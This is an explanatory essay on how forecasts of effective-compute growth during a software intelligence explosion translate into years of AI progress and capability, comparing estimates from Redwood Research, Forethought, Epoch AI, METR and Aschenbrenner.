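# Converting growth in effective compute into AI capability beyond human experts

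## What effective compute measures and what it leaves out

Effective compute is the amount of computation used to train an AI system multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. Forecasters use it to estimate how far AI might advance once AI systems take over the research that improves them. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, an essay from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, gives a median estimate of about six orders of magnitude of growth in the first year. An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so this is a millionfold increase.

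Effective compute measures inputs, but most people who see a figure like a million-fold gain want to know about outputs: how skilled the resulting systems would be, how fast they would work, and how many could run at once. Predicting these outputs from effective compute is a bit like predicting what a country's graduates can do from its spending on schools. The two are surely connected, but it is hard to work out how much a given increase in one changes the other.

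### Training a model and running it

The AI systems discussed here are large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text and can then write, program and reason. Training adjusts billions of a model's internal numbers, a little at a time, to improve its outputs. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations).

The longest-established stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that this simple process is the source of modern AI's intelligence, and that the other methods mostly harness it. The standard score for pretraining is the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next,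 averaged over a test text. Perplexity is the loss with the logarithm undone. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

Post-training follows pretraining and relies heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, explains that models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants at this stage. Kaplan also points out that pretraining loss does not depend on post-training.

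Training compute also excludes the compute that a finished model uses each time it runs. This use grows when the model reasons longer before it answers, or when a company runs more copies in parallel. It determines how much work a given stock of chips can do.

### Scaling curves

Pretraining loss falls in a regular way as training compute grows. Over a wide range it follows a power law, L = k × C^(−b). Here C is training compute, k and b are constants that researchers fit to data, and L is the part of the loss that better training could remove. (Text is partly unpredictable, so some loss always remains.)

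If b = 0.05, for example, ten times the compute multiplies L by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, and the next tenfold increase multiplies it by 0.89 again. Six OOMs therefore cut L roughly in half. On a graph with two logarithmic axes, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, the curve is a straight line. Every OOM of compute lowers L by the same distance on the graph, but each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before.

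Something similar can happen in post-training. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that it designed the reinforcement learning for its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 to give "sustained log-linear climbs" over thousands of training steps, meaning scores rise by roughly equal amounts each time the amount of training is multiplied by the same factor. One company's report on one model is weak evidence for a general law.

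The loss curve alone can't show whether halving the loss is a large improvement in ability. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses OpenAI's figures for 13 of its models. The logarithm of perplexity, tested on OpenAI's own code, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Progress on this measure became seven times faster, but the rate doesn't correspond to any particular skill. Kaplan notes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but someone still has to work out what a given drop in loss means for ability.

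For this reason, discussions of effective compute often plot capability on the vertical axis instead of loss. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, draws capability as a straight line against the logarithm of training compute, and acknowledges that this is oversimplified. An ordinary test score wouldn't work as the measure of capability, because it can't go above 100% while the line keeps rising.

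### Multiplying by efficiency

A better training method moves the whole curve to the left: the same performance now takes less compute. The size of the shift is the compute-equivalent gain. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the simplest case, in which a gain of 2x means reaching the same loss with half the compute. The same shift also allows a developer to keep the compute and get a better model, and effective compute describes that better model by the size of the old-style run that would match it:

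effective compute = compute-equivalent gain × training compute

Suppose a laboratory finds a training method three times as efficient as its old one and uses it in a run ten times as big. Effective compute rises 30-fold, because the old method would have needed a run 30 times the original size to do as well. In orders of magnitude (OOMs), the bigger run adds 1 and the better method adds about 0.48, for a total of about 1.48.

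Hernandez and Brown found in 2020 that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, had fallen 44-fold. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every eight to nine months from 2012 to 2023. The gain from a single invention is harder to estimate. The same paper credits the transformer, the network design most language models now use, with a gain of between 3x and 46x.

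The name "algorithmic progress" is a little misleading, because much of the gain comes from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on different combinations of each year's public training recipe and public text collection, from 2019 to 2025. They found a 12-fold efficiency gain from data and a 3.7-fold gain from training recipes. If the two gains multiply, they come to about 44-fold in six years, or a little under 2x a year. Because data contributes to the gain, "software" here covers everything apart from the quantity of compute: algorithms, data and post-training.

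Epoch AI's best guess for all software progress is far higher, around 10x a year, with an 80% range from 2x to 50x. The two figures don't directly contradict each other, because Patel and Han worked at small scale, with public methods and with pretraining only, but the multiplier is still not well measured.

A compute-equivalent gain is, by definition, a gain on a particular test. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* acknowledges that the choice of test is somewhat arbitrary and changes the answer. For example, training text rich in mathematics might cut the compute needed for a given algebra score by a factor of ten but barely affect the loss on newspaper articles, and both multipliers would be correct. Patel and Han faced a version of this problem. Because they were varying the training data, they could not fairly compare models by their loss on one fixed text, so they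 used a set of ten relatively easy benchmarks.

Epoch AI says that none of the existing estimates fully captures post-training, because companies publish so little about how much compute they use for it. The formula also has no term for compute at run time, so it leaves out any improvement a model gets from thinking longer. And it assumes that a method that helps as much as tripling compute on a small run will help as much as tripling it on a large one, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) disputes. If the old method could never reach the new performance, however large the run, the formula gives no number, because no finite multiple of compute describes the improvement.

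### The software intelligence explosion

These numbers matter because of the idea of an intelligence explosion. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In the software version, AI systems take over research into algorithms, data and training. Their discoveries make the next systems smarter, or let them run on less compute so that there can be more of them, and those systems do still more research on the same stock of chips. Holding hardware fixed is partly a simplification and partly a judgement about timing. *Three types of intelligence explosion* argues that AI will probably automate the software loop first and that this loop has the shortest delays, since each round requires training a new model but not building new chip factories. Sceptics accept that progress would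 speed up but expect something to stop it from running away. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives their main reasons: new algorithms may get harder to find, and software advances may depend on physical resources such as compute, which are slow to expand.

Economists frame the disagreement as whether feedback outweighs diminishing returns. With hardware fixed, doubling the efficiency of AI systems doubles the research labour they can supply. Progress then accelerates if doubling all the research done so far more than doubles efficiency, and slows if it less than doubles efficiency. According to Epoch AI, published estimates fall on both sides of this threshold. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) add a second feedback loop, in which higher economic output pays for more research. In their simulation,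 full automation of software research plus 5% automation elsewhere leads to a singularity (growth without limit in finite time) within six years. They describe the simulation as simple, and nobody expects literally infinite growth.

Forecasts usually start from the point when AI research is fully automated. Redwood Research's essay counts research as fully automated if removing all but five or ten of the humans would slow progress by less than 5%, after a short time for adjustment. The definition keeps a few people because some trivial task might turn out to need a person, and that task alone could otherwise prevent research from counting as fully automated.

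AI companies have not yet reached this point, though AI already does part of the work. Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast in November 2026 as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). That estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot really check the figure.

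Forecasts of an explosion come out in orders of magnitude (OOMs) mostly because of how forecasters make them. They start with the rate at which human researchers have been improving efficiency and estimate how many times faster automated researchers would go. If efficiency normally grows by a factor of g each year and research runs m times as fast, efficiency grows by a factor of gᵐ in one year, or m × log₁₀(g) OOMs. With m = 10, a g of 3 gives 4.8 OOMs, or about 59,000-fold growth, and Epoch AI's best guess of g = 10 gives 10 OOMs, or ten billion-fold growth. These results aren't forecasts, because the arithmetic ignores diminishing returns, but they show how a disagreement about one year of ordinary progress can grow into a gap of about five OOMs.

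Redwood Research's median of six OOMs assumes full automation and a company going as fast as it can. Epoch AI's essay is much more skeptical. It gives about a 15% chance of five OOMs of software progress in a year, mainly because of a suspicion that software gains depend on ever-larger training runs, which fixed hardware would not allow.

### From a million-fold gain to a description of abilities

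Even if everyone agreed on six OOMs, that would not settle how far AI capability would exceed that of human experts. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that many mathematical models of an intelligence explosion track efficiency, so they describe an "efficiency explosion", or an explosion of labour. These models could understate the change, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. But the paper also warns against assuming that enough effective compute brings every ability. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning on tasks with answers that a computer can check. Where no such check exists, performance might level off, and a system with unlimited effective compute could still fall short of humans in some fields.

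Redwood Research's essay attempts the whole conversion. Its author calls it more speculative and confusing than usual, which seems fair, and anyone who tries it has to find roughly the following:

1. The size of the gain. This means a number of OOMs, a starting point and a period, and also which part comes from software and which from extra hardware.
2. The same gain in years of recent progress, which gives a more familiar unit. It requires an estimate of how much effective compute a normal year adds.
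3. Some reason to believe the multiplier at the frontier. Researchers mostly measure efficiency by how cheaply a new method matches an old result, and an explosion is about results that no one has had before.
4. An exchange rate between OOMs and skill. For this there has to be a scale of ability that carries on past the best humans, along with data on how far an OOM has moved models along it.
5. A division of the gain. Better software can make a model smarter, faster or cheaper to copy, and a forecast that spends the full gain on all of these at once has counted it more than once.
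6. A milestone to compare the result with, such as an AI that matches the best human researchers, in a definition strict enough that one could tell whether a system had met it.
7. An estimate of practical value. Skill far above the best human might transform one field and add little in another where experiments, materials or plain luck set the pace.

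## Expressing the size of the gain in years of recent progress

A year of recent progress means all the improvement in AI during a typical recent year, from both bigger training runs and better software. The size of a gain in years is its size in OOMs divided by the number of OOMs that a typical recent year adds. For example, if effective compute usually grows tenfold (one OOM) a year, a gain of three OOMs equals three years of progress.

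Expressing the gain in years of recent progress makes it easier to grasp because people remember those years. Hardly anyone has a feel for a thousandfold rise in effective compute, but someone who used a chatbot in 2023 and again in 2026 has some feel for three years of progress. The unit also suits forecasters who start by asking how much faster automated research would go. If overall progress runs at five times its normal pace for a year, the result is five years of progress, and the forecaster doesn't have to measure effective compute.

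Redwood Research calls the unit a reasonable "qualitative intuition pump", but adds that it isn't obvious what five more years of normal progress would look like starting from AI that can already do all AI research. A more basic difficulty is that forecasters don't all mean the same thing by a year of progress.

### Two forecasts in years

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of overall progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one year. The chances of compressing the same amounts of progress into four months or less are about 40% and 10%.

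These figures come from a simulation that starts when an AI company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Compute is held fixed from then on. Software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times as fast as it was in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. Progress then speeds up if r, the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles, is above 1, and slows down if r is below 1. Forethought starts r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and lowers it steadily to zero as software approaches a ceiling 6 to 16 OOMs above its starting point.

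Forethought ran the simulation many times with values drawn from these ranges and counted how often each outcome occurred. The unrounded results for three and ten years were 57% and 18%, though Forethought warns readers to take at most one significant figure seriously. The ceiling is the least certain input, and it matters most for the extreme results. At tenfold growth a year, ten years of progress requires a ceiling at least ten OOMs above the starting point. Thirty years of progress in one year would require 30 OOMs, or a new kind of AI whose progress didn't depend on effective compute in the usual way.

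Redwood Research's median forecast is about five years of overall progress in the first year after full automation. Its essay assumes that effective compute normally grows about 15-fold a year, or roughly 1.2 OOMs, so five years of progress equals the six OOMs forecast earlier.

The two forecasts look fairly close when measured in years. Forethought gives a 57% chance of at least three years, so its median is a little above three, while Redwood Research's is five. They are further apart in OOMs, at a little over three and six respectively, because Redwood Research equates a year of progress with a 15-fold increase in effective compute and Forethought with a tenfold increase. Part of the remaining gap may come from the starting points, since Forethought's AI systems only match the researchers they replace, while Redwood Research imagines systems close to the best human research scientists.

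### Overall years and software years

AI progress normally comes from growth in both compute and software. In Forethought's simulation compute doesn't grow, so all the progress has to come from software. Forethought assumes that software has recently been responsible for half of AI progress, so three years of overall progress take six years' worth of software progress.

It is easy to go wrong when turning those six software years back into OOMs. Forethought's paper contains three different rates that a reader might reasonably use:

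| What the rate measures | Growth in a normal software year | OOMs a year | Six software years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's half of tenfold growth in effective compute | 3.2x | 0.50 | 3.0 OOMs |
| Training efficiency, doubling every 6 months | 4x | 0.60 | 3.6 OOMs |
| Software in units of parallel labour, doubling every 3 months | 16x | 1.20 | 7.2 OOMs |

The first two rates measure nearly the same thing and differ only because the evidence is rough. Forethought starts from an estimate that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months, then shortens this to six months to account for post-training, which gives fourfold growth a year. If software grows at that rate and accounts for half of all progress, the overall rate is 16-fold a year (4 × 4), which is closer to Redwood Research's figure than to the tenfold growth Forethought uses elsewhere.

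The third rate measures how quickly software "doubles" in the simulation, where a doubling is an improvement as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI in parallel. Doubling training efficiency is more useful than that, because a developer can use it to train a smarter model. Forethought values it at about two doublings of the number of copies, a compromise between estimates from small machine-learning experiments (about 1.7) and studies of human productivity (about 2.5). The doubling time therefore falls from six months to three.

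So 7.2 OOMs is correct in the simulation's own unit, but it does not measure effective compute. Treating it as effective compute would overstate the gain by 4.2 OOMs compared with the first row, a factor of about 16,000. The mistake is easy to miss because 1.2 OOMs a year is also, by coincidence, Redwood Research's rate for overall effective compute.

The same paper also uses "six years" in two senses that are easy to confuse. It explains that compressing three years of overall progress into one means six years of software progress, and later that six years would be a millionfold increase in effective compute. The second figure counts years of overall progress. Six years of software progress is only about a thousandfold increase, and a millionfold increase takes twelve. When Forethought describes what a millionfold increase might produce, the increase is therefore twice as large, in orders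 of magnitude, as the three-year outcome to which it gives a 60% chance.

### How much of a year comes from software

The software share affects some forecasts much more than others. If a forecaster starts with a number of OOMs and knows the normal overall growth rate of effective compute, the split between compute and software makes no difference. For example, six OOMs at tenfold growth a year equals six years of overall progress, whatever the split.

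The split does matter to anyone who begins with a speed-up in software research. Let s be the software share, m the speed of software progress relative to normal, and c the speed of compute growth relative to normal. Then:

overall speed = s × m + (1 − s) × c

With compute fixed, c is zero, so Forethought's median research speed-up of 8 gives an initial overall speed of 4 when s is 0.5. The same speed-up would give 2.4 if s were 0.3 and 6.4 if s were 0.8.

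Software's assumed share of AI progress also affects the inputs. In an earlier survey, five AI researchers estimated how much this level of automation would speed up AI progress as a whole. Their answers ranged from 2x to 20x, with a geometric mean of 5x. Forethought divided this mean by a software share of one half to get a 10x speed-up in software progress. A share of two-thirds would have given 7.5x.

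Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, does a similar calculation with compute still growing at its normal rate. If software alone doubles the speed of overall progress, software must be improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. In the formula above, c is 1 and the overall speed is 2, so the software speedup is 3 if software's share is one half and 2.5 if its share is two-thirds.

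Software's share of the growth in effective compute is uncertain. Forethought assumes it is half, and its online tool lets users change that assumption. Estimates of annual software gains vary too widely to narrow it down much. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year and software contributes a factor of 3, close to what a doubling every eight months gives, software's share on a logarithmic scale is about 41%. If software contributes a factor of 10, its share is about 85%.

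### A normal year includes growth

AI companies have been hiring more researchers and buying more chips every year, and a normal year's progress depends on both. Redwood Research explicitly defines its five years of progress as what human researchers would have achieved in that time without AI's help, with their numbers and compute still rising along the usual trend. A company that stopped adding researchers and chips would make less than a "year" of progress over the next twelve months, and even less over the twelve months after that.

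New ideas get harder to find, and Cotra explains that growth in staff and compute has roughly made up for this. Later years of progress therefore take more effort than earlier ones, so five years of progress takes more than five times the work of the first year. In a software explosion, AI labour has to supply nearly all of the extra effort.

Cotra estimates that even doubling progress would require software to improve 2 to 3 times as fast. Her simple model treats research labour and compute for experiments as equally important, so software progress grows with the square root of labour if compute is fixed, and the speedup takes 4 to 9 times the labour. After several months at the faster pace, the easier discoveries have been made and the requirement rises to perhaps 10 times. This fits with informal reports from Anthropic's staff that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, but Cotra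 calls the whole estimate very uncertain. It also depends heavily on the square root, which is an assumption about how well labour can replace experiments.

Hardware growth during the explosion would have a smaller effect. Forethought leaves it out, though it acknowledges that compute would probably keep increasing. With half of normal progress coming from compute, a year of ordinary compute growth would add about half a year of progress, so three years of progress in one year would become about three and a half.

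### Correcting for help that AI has already given

A forecast can count the same acceleration twice if AI was already speeding up research during the years it extrapolates from. Redwood Research gives an example of how to avoid this. Suppose AI systems match the median employee of an AI company at the start of 2027 and the company's best few researchers at the start of 2028, when research becomes fully automated. Suppose also that a forecaster expects five normal years of progress during 2028.

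A forecaster overstates the gain by taking a speed-up measured against research without AI and multiplying it by the pace of a year in which AI was already helping. AI covered the distance from median to best in one year, 2027, but its help may have made progress that year three times as fast as normal. In that case the distance took three normal years of progress, and five more normal years would cover it only 5/3, or about 1.7, times. Treating 2027 as a normal year would give five times instead.

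One can also make the correction from the other side. Five normal years equal 1.7 years at the pace of 2027, and at that pace AI covers the distance once a year, so the answer is again 1.7. Both methods need an estimate of how much AI was helping in 2027, which a company might find hard to measure even for its own work. Redwood Research also notes that if full automation comes sooner, progress on the way there must have been faster, so extrapolating from that period predicts a faster explosion.

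Earlier AI systems would also have used up some of the easy discoveries. Forethought gives the example of a system good enough to speed up software progress 30-fold. Its predecessors may already have sped it up tenfold, which would leave less to find. Forethought acknowledges that its main simulation leaves this out and therefore overestimates the size of the explosion.

Forethought tries to fix this with a second version that begins earlier, with AI adding 10% to the pace of software progress and its contribution growing over five years. The chance of at least three years of progress in one year hardly changes, at 59%. The chance of at least ten years rises to 32%, surprisingly, since the change was meant to correct an overestimate. Forethought says this is probably because the second version also uses more favourable inputs. It raises the median of r from 1.2 to 1.7 and the median distance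 to the ceiling from 11 to 14 OOMs, on the grounds that the simulation now starts further back. Because these inputs changed along with the starting point, the comparison can't show how much the missing discoveries matter.

### The recent rate keeps changing

All of this assumes a stable recent rate to measure against. The best evidence on the rate comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines many benchmarks. According to Epoch AI, the top score began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. METR's time horizon, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long they take people, began growing 40% faster in October of that year. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning.

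Forethought's baseline of 2020–2024 lies mostly before this change. If the ECI is a fair measure, three years of progress at the old pace would take only about 1.6 years at the new one. The forecast hasn't become smaller, but "three years of recent progress" now means nearly twice as much progress as it did under that baseline.

In November 2026, METR found that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks was roughly twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That is roughly two years of earlier progress in one year, so something like a small version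 of Forethought's forecast has already happened at one company.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that this lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump followed by a return to the old trend. Lorica (2026) observes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work.

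The blogger nostalgebraist, on the notes page *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), gives a good reason not to multiply the two accelerations together and conclude that AI now progresses almost four times as fast as it did before 2024. The 2024 acceleration was mainly OpenAI's, and Anthropic's models showed no sign of it at the time. Anthropic's acceleration came in late 2025 and put it in the lead, so each company sped up about twofold only once. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set an ECI record of 174, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. That result is consistent with a new leader moving faster but doesn't explain why.

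The correction described above depends on what caused the acceleration. METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute is not responsible. If that guess is right, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old rate (1 + 0.2 × 0.9), and a forecaster would have to remove most of the speed-up before treating the past year as a normal one.

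nostalgebraist suspects instead that Anthropic has simply reached large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. If so, the faster pace is mostly the work of human researchers, the normal year has become bigger, and there is little to strip out. METR agrees that causes other than AI probably played a part in late 2025, but its reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration are among the material Anthropic redacted. Until outsiders can see that evidence, a forecast in years should give its result under both assumptions.

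The table shows how these disagreements change the number of years of recent progress that a gain of six OOMs represents. The last two rows assume that capability rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, so progress at 1.9 times the pace means 1.9 times as many OOMs a year.

| Annual growth | What is growing | OOMs a year | Six OOMs in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8x | Training efficiency, doubling every 8 months | 0.45 | 13.3 |
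| 3.2x | Software, as half of tenfold overall growth | 0.50 | 12.0 |
| 4x | Training efficiency including post-training, doubling every 6 months | 0.60 | 10.0 |
| 10x | Effective compute overall | 1.00 | 6.0 |
| 15x | Effective compute overall, higher estimate | 1.18 | 5.1 |
| About 80x | Tenfold overall growth at 1.9 times the pace | 1.90 | 3.2 |
| About 170x | 15-fold overall growth at 1.9 times the pace | 2.23 | 2.7 |

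The same gain equals anywhere from under 3 to more than 13 years of recent progress. Much of that range comes from mixing years of software progress with years of overall progress, which forecasters can avoid by stating which they mean. The overall rates alone still give answers that vary by a factor of more than two, mostly because they use different baseline periods.

The problem also affects small speed-ups. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) expects full automation to make AI progress 2 to 3 times as fast even without a runaway feedback loop. If the baseline is the pace of 2024 and most of 2025, Anthropic may already be close to that speed. If the baseline is Anthropic's pace in late 2026, full automation would produce roughly 4 to 6 years of progress at the older pace in each calendar year.

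## Comparing the gain with past jumps between model generations

Forecasters can also make a six-OOM gain concrete by comparing it with the gap between two models that people have already used. They estimate how many OOMs of effective compute separate the older model from the newer one, and describe how the models' abilities differ. Dividing the forecast gain by the OOMs in the past jump gives the number of such jumps to expect. If the two models were three OOMs apart, a six-OOM gain would equal two jumps of that size.

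The division is easy, but counting the OOMs and describing the difference fairly are hard. The method also assumes that an OOM will add about as much ability in the future as it did in the past.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

A well-known comparison of model generations appears in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. It covers three OpenAI models, giving Epoch AI's estimate of each model's training compute and a school age for its abilities.

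| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | OOMs above the previous model | School age | Typical abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | About 4 × 10^21 | – | Preschooler | A few plausible sentences; trouble counting to five |
| GPT-3 (2020) | About 3 × 10^23 | About 2 | Elementary schooler | Coherent paragraphs, very basic arithmetic, simple code |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 8 × 10^24 to 4 × 10^25 | About 1.5 to 2 | Smart high schooler | Long programs, debugging, competition mathematics |

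Aschenbrenner estimates that GPT-4 used roughly 3,000 to 10,000 times as much training compute as GPT-2, a difference of 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs). (The low end of the range for GPT-4's compute would actually give 2,000 times, or 3.3 OOMs.) Better algorithms add another 1 to 2 OOMs, for a total of 4.5 to 6.

The evidence for the algorithmic part is thinner because the leading companies had stopped publishing their methods. GPT-3 was basically a larger GPT-2, so most of the algorithmic gain must have come after GPT-3. GPT-4 cost customers about as much at launch as GPT-3 had, though it was far more capable. Aschenbrenner uses this in what he calls a naive calculation, which suggests that algorithms supplied about half of the growth in effective compute between those two models. One known improvement, a better rule for balancing a model's size against the amount of text it trains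 on, provided at least a 3x gain by itself.

Aschenbrenner describes a third source of progress, "unhobbling", but leaves it out of the count. Unhobbling lets a model use abilities it already has, for example by training it on people's ratings of its answers, letting it write out its reasoning, or giving it tools. On a set of METR tasks that require a model to act on its own, the GPT-4 base model succeeded 5% of the time, the version OpenAI released 20%, and a version with later post-training and better tools nearly 40%. An Epoch AI survey found that techniques of this kind typically improve results on many benchmarks as much as using 5 to 30 times the compute would.

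The 4.5 to 6 OOMs exclude gains from unhobbling, but "smart high schooler" describes GPT-4 after post-training, when it already had those gains. Adding 5x to 30x for unhobbling, or 0.7 to 1.5 OOMs, brings the whole jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 to between 5.2 and 7.5 OOMs. A forecast of six OOMs that counts post-training as part of software should be compared with this larger figure. The forecast then equals about 0.8 to 1.2 such jumps, instead of the 1 to 1.3 from the original count.

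### The projection to 2027

Aschenbrenner expected effective compute to grow by 2 to 3 orders of magnitude (OOMs) from extra compute and 1 to 3 OOMs from better algorithms between GPT-4 and the end of 2027. His best guess was about five OOMs in total, which would be another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He calculated that this would be enough to cut a three-month training run for a GPT-4-level model to about a minute. He also expected further unhobbling to turn chatbots into agents that work on projects independently.

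Aschenbrenner reasoned that if one such jump took models from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high schooler, the next would probably produce models that outperform PhDs and the best experts in a field. He called it "strikingly plausible" that models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. He also warned that the error bars were large and that progress could stall if companies ran out of training data.

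With about a year left, the projection of abilities is holding up quite well. AI companies now use agents throughout their own research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. That is still far from Aschenbrenner's standard of an AI that could fully automate a researcher's job. Humans also supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models. But such a large rise in six months is not the stagnation that some people were predicting when he wrote.

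### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT to o3

Forethought makes a similar comparison without the school ages. It took three years to get from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, and three more to reach o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025. Forethought imagines that much progress in one year, from software alone, starting with systems that already match top human experts in every part of AI research. It concludes that the resulting systems would be significantly superhuman in many broad domains.

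In this version, the number of OOMs is calculated from elapsed time. At Forethought's rate of tenfold growth in effective compute a year, each three-year jump equals three OOMs. To apply the comparison to future growth, Forethought assumes that each doubling of effective compute will continue to improve capabilities as much as it has in recent years.

Measuring the jump from GPT-2 to ChatGPT in years may understate it. Aschenbrenner's total is 1.1 to 1.5 OOMs a year from GPT-2 to GPT-4, even without unhobbling, and about two OOMs came in the single year between GPT-2 and GPT-3. He describes that year as unusual because OpenAI went from something like a small experiment to using a whole data centre. The three years from GPT-2 to ChatGPT therefore probably contained more than three OOMs, so a three-OOM explosion would be a somewhat smaller jump.

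### School ages and human experts

The steps between school ages aren't equal in effective compute. GPT-2 to GPT-3 took about two OOMs. GPT-3 to GPT-4 took between 2.5 and 4, if nearly all the algorithmic gain came in that period, along with most of the unhobbling. These two steps don't show how many OOMs the next one should take.

Aschenbrenner also remarks that AI has been developing about three times as fast as a child, but this comparison stops being useful at about the level where a software intelligence explosion would begin. At that rate, four more years would turn a 17-year-old into a 29-year-old, which is a reasonable picture of a young expert. Another four years would bring the age to 41, and four more to 53. People keep learning at those ages, but not in leaps like the one from preschool to high school.

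Matching each model to a single age also leaves out how uneven its abilities were. Some of GPT-2's most impressive passages were the best of ten attempts. GPT-4 outscored most high schoolers on standard exams, but it couldn't work independently on a project for a week, as many high schoolers can. Comparing the models on long projects would have shown a much smaller jump.

A more serious problem is that the calibration relies entirely on models below expert level. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 learned mostly by predicting human-written text, much of it by people more capable than the models. A model can improve a lot by imitating more capable people, but once it matches the best researchers, there is no writing by better ones to learn from.

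Aschenbrenner illustrates the difference with AlphaGo, the first AI system to beat the world's best players at Go. AlphaGo began by imitating the games of human experts, then became superhuman by playing millions of games against itself. He argues that language models would need an equivalent of self-play to surpass human intelligence. Reinforcement learning has since provided something similar for problems whose answers a computer can check. This is a good reason to expect progress beyond human level in those areas, but the next jump will come from a different kind of training, so the number of OOMs between GPT-2 and GPT-4 is a poor guide to how far that training will go.

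### What each jump was made of

The newer jumps already differ in this way. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but they scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI finds that the top ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Over three years, those rates would add 42 and 18 points. Anyone who uses a past jump as a yardstick is implicitly choosing one of these rates.

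Reasoning models also use more compute at run time, which the count of training OOMs leaves out. In 2024 Aschenbrenner estimated that a model could make good use of a few hundred tokens of reasoning, equivalent to a few minutes of human thought, and that millions of tokens would amount to months. He guessed at the benefit of this extra reasoning from a 2021 experiment on the board game Hex, in which about 1.2 OOMs of extra run-time compute could replace one OOM of training compute. If language models behaved similarly, four OOMs of extra run-time compute might help as much as about three OOMs of extra training compute, which is very roughly the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

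A board game is weak evidence for how language models behave. Thinking 10,000 times as long about each problem also takes about 10,000 times the compute, so a company with a fixed stock of chips could work on only one ten-thousandth as many problems at once, unless better software reduced the compute needed per token. If part of a past jump came from longer thinking, repeating it during a software explosion would use up some of the gain that could otherwise go to running more copies.

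### If the compute estimates are wrong

Counting the OOMs also requires knowing how much compute each model used. Companies rarely publish this, so outsiders infer it from chips, prices and running costs. Their estimates for GPT-4 alone differ by a factor of five, or 0.7 OOMs.

In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He wrote that public estimates had typically been too high and that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capabilities. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong discussion, adds that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish later confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

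One commenter there, Vladimir Nesov, had estimated that Anthropic used 3 × 10^26 operations to pretrain its Claude Opus 4 models. He now thinks a quarter of that may be closer. His new guess assumes half as many chips and a more precise number format, in which each chip performs about half as many operations a second. His original estimate was careful, but it could still have been too high by 0.6 OOMs.

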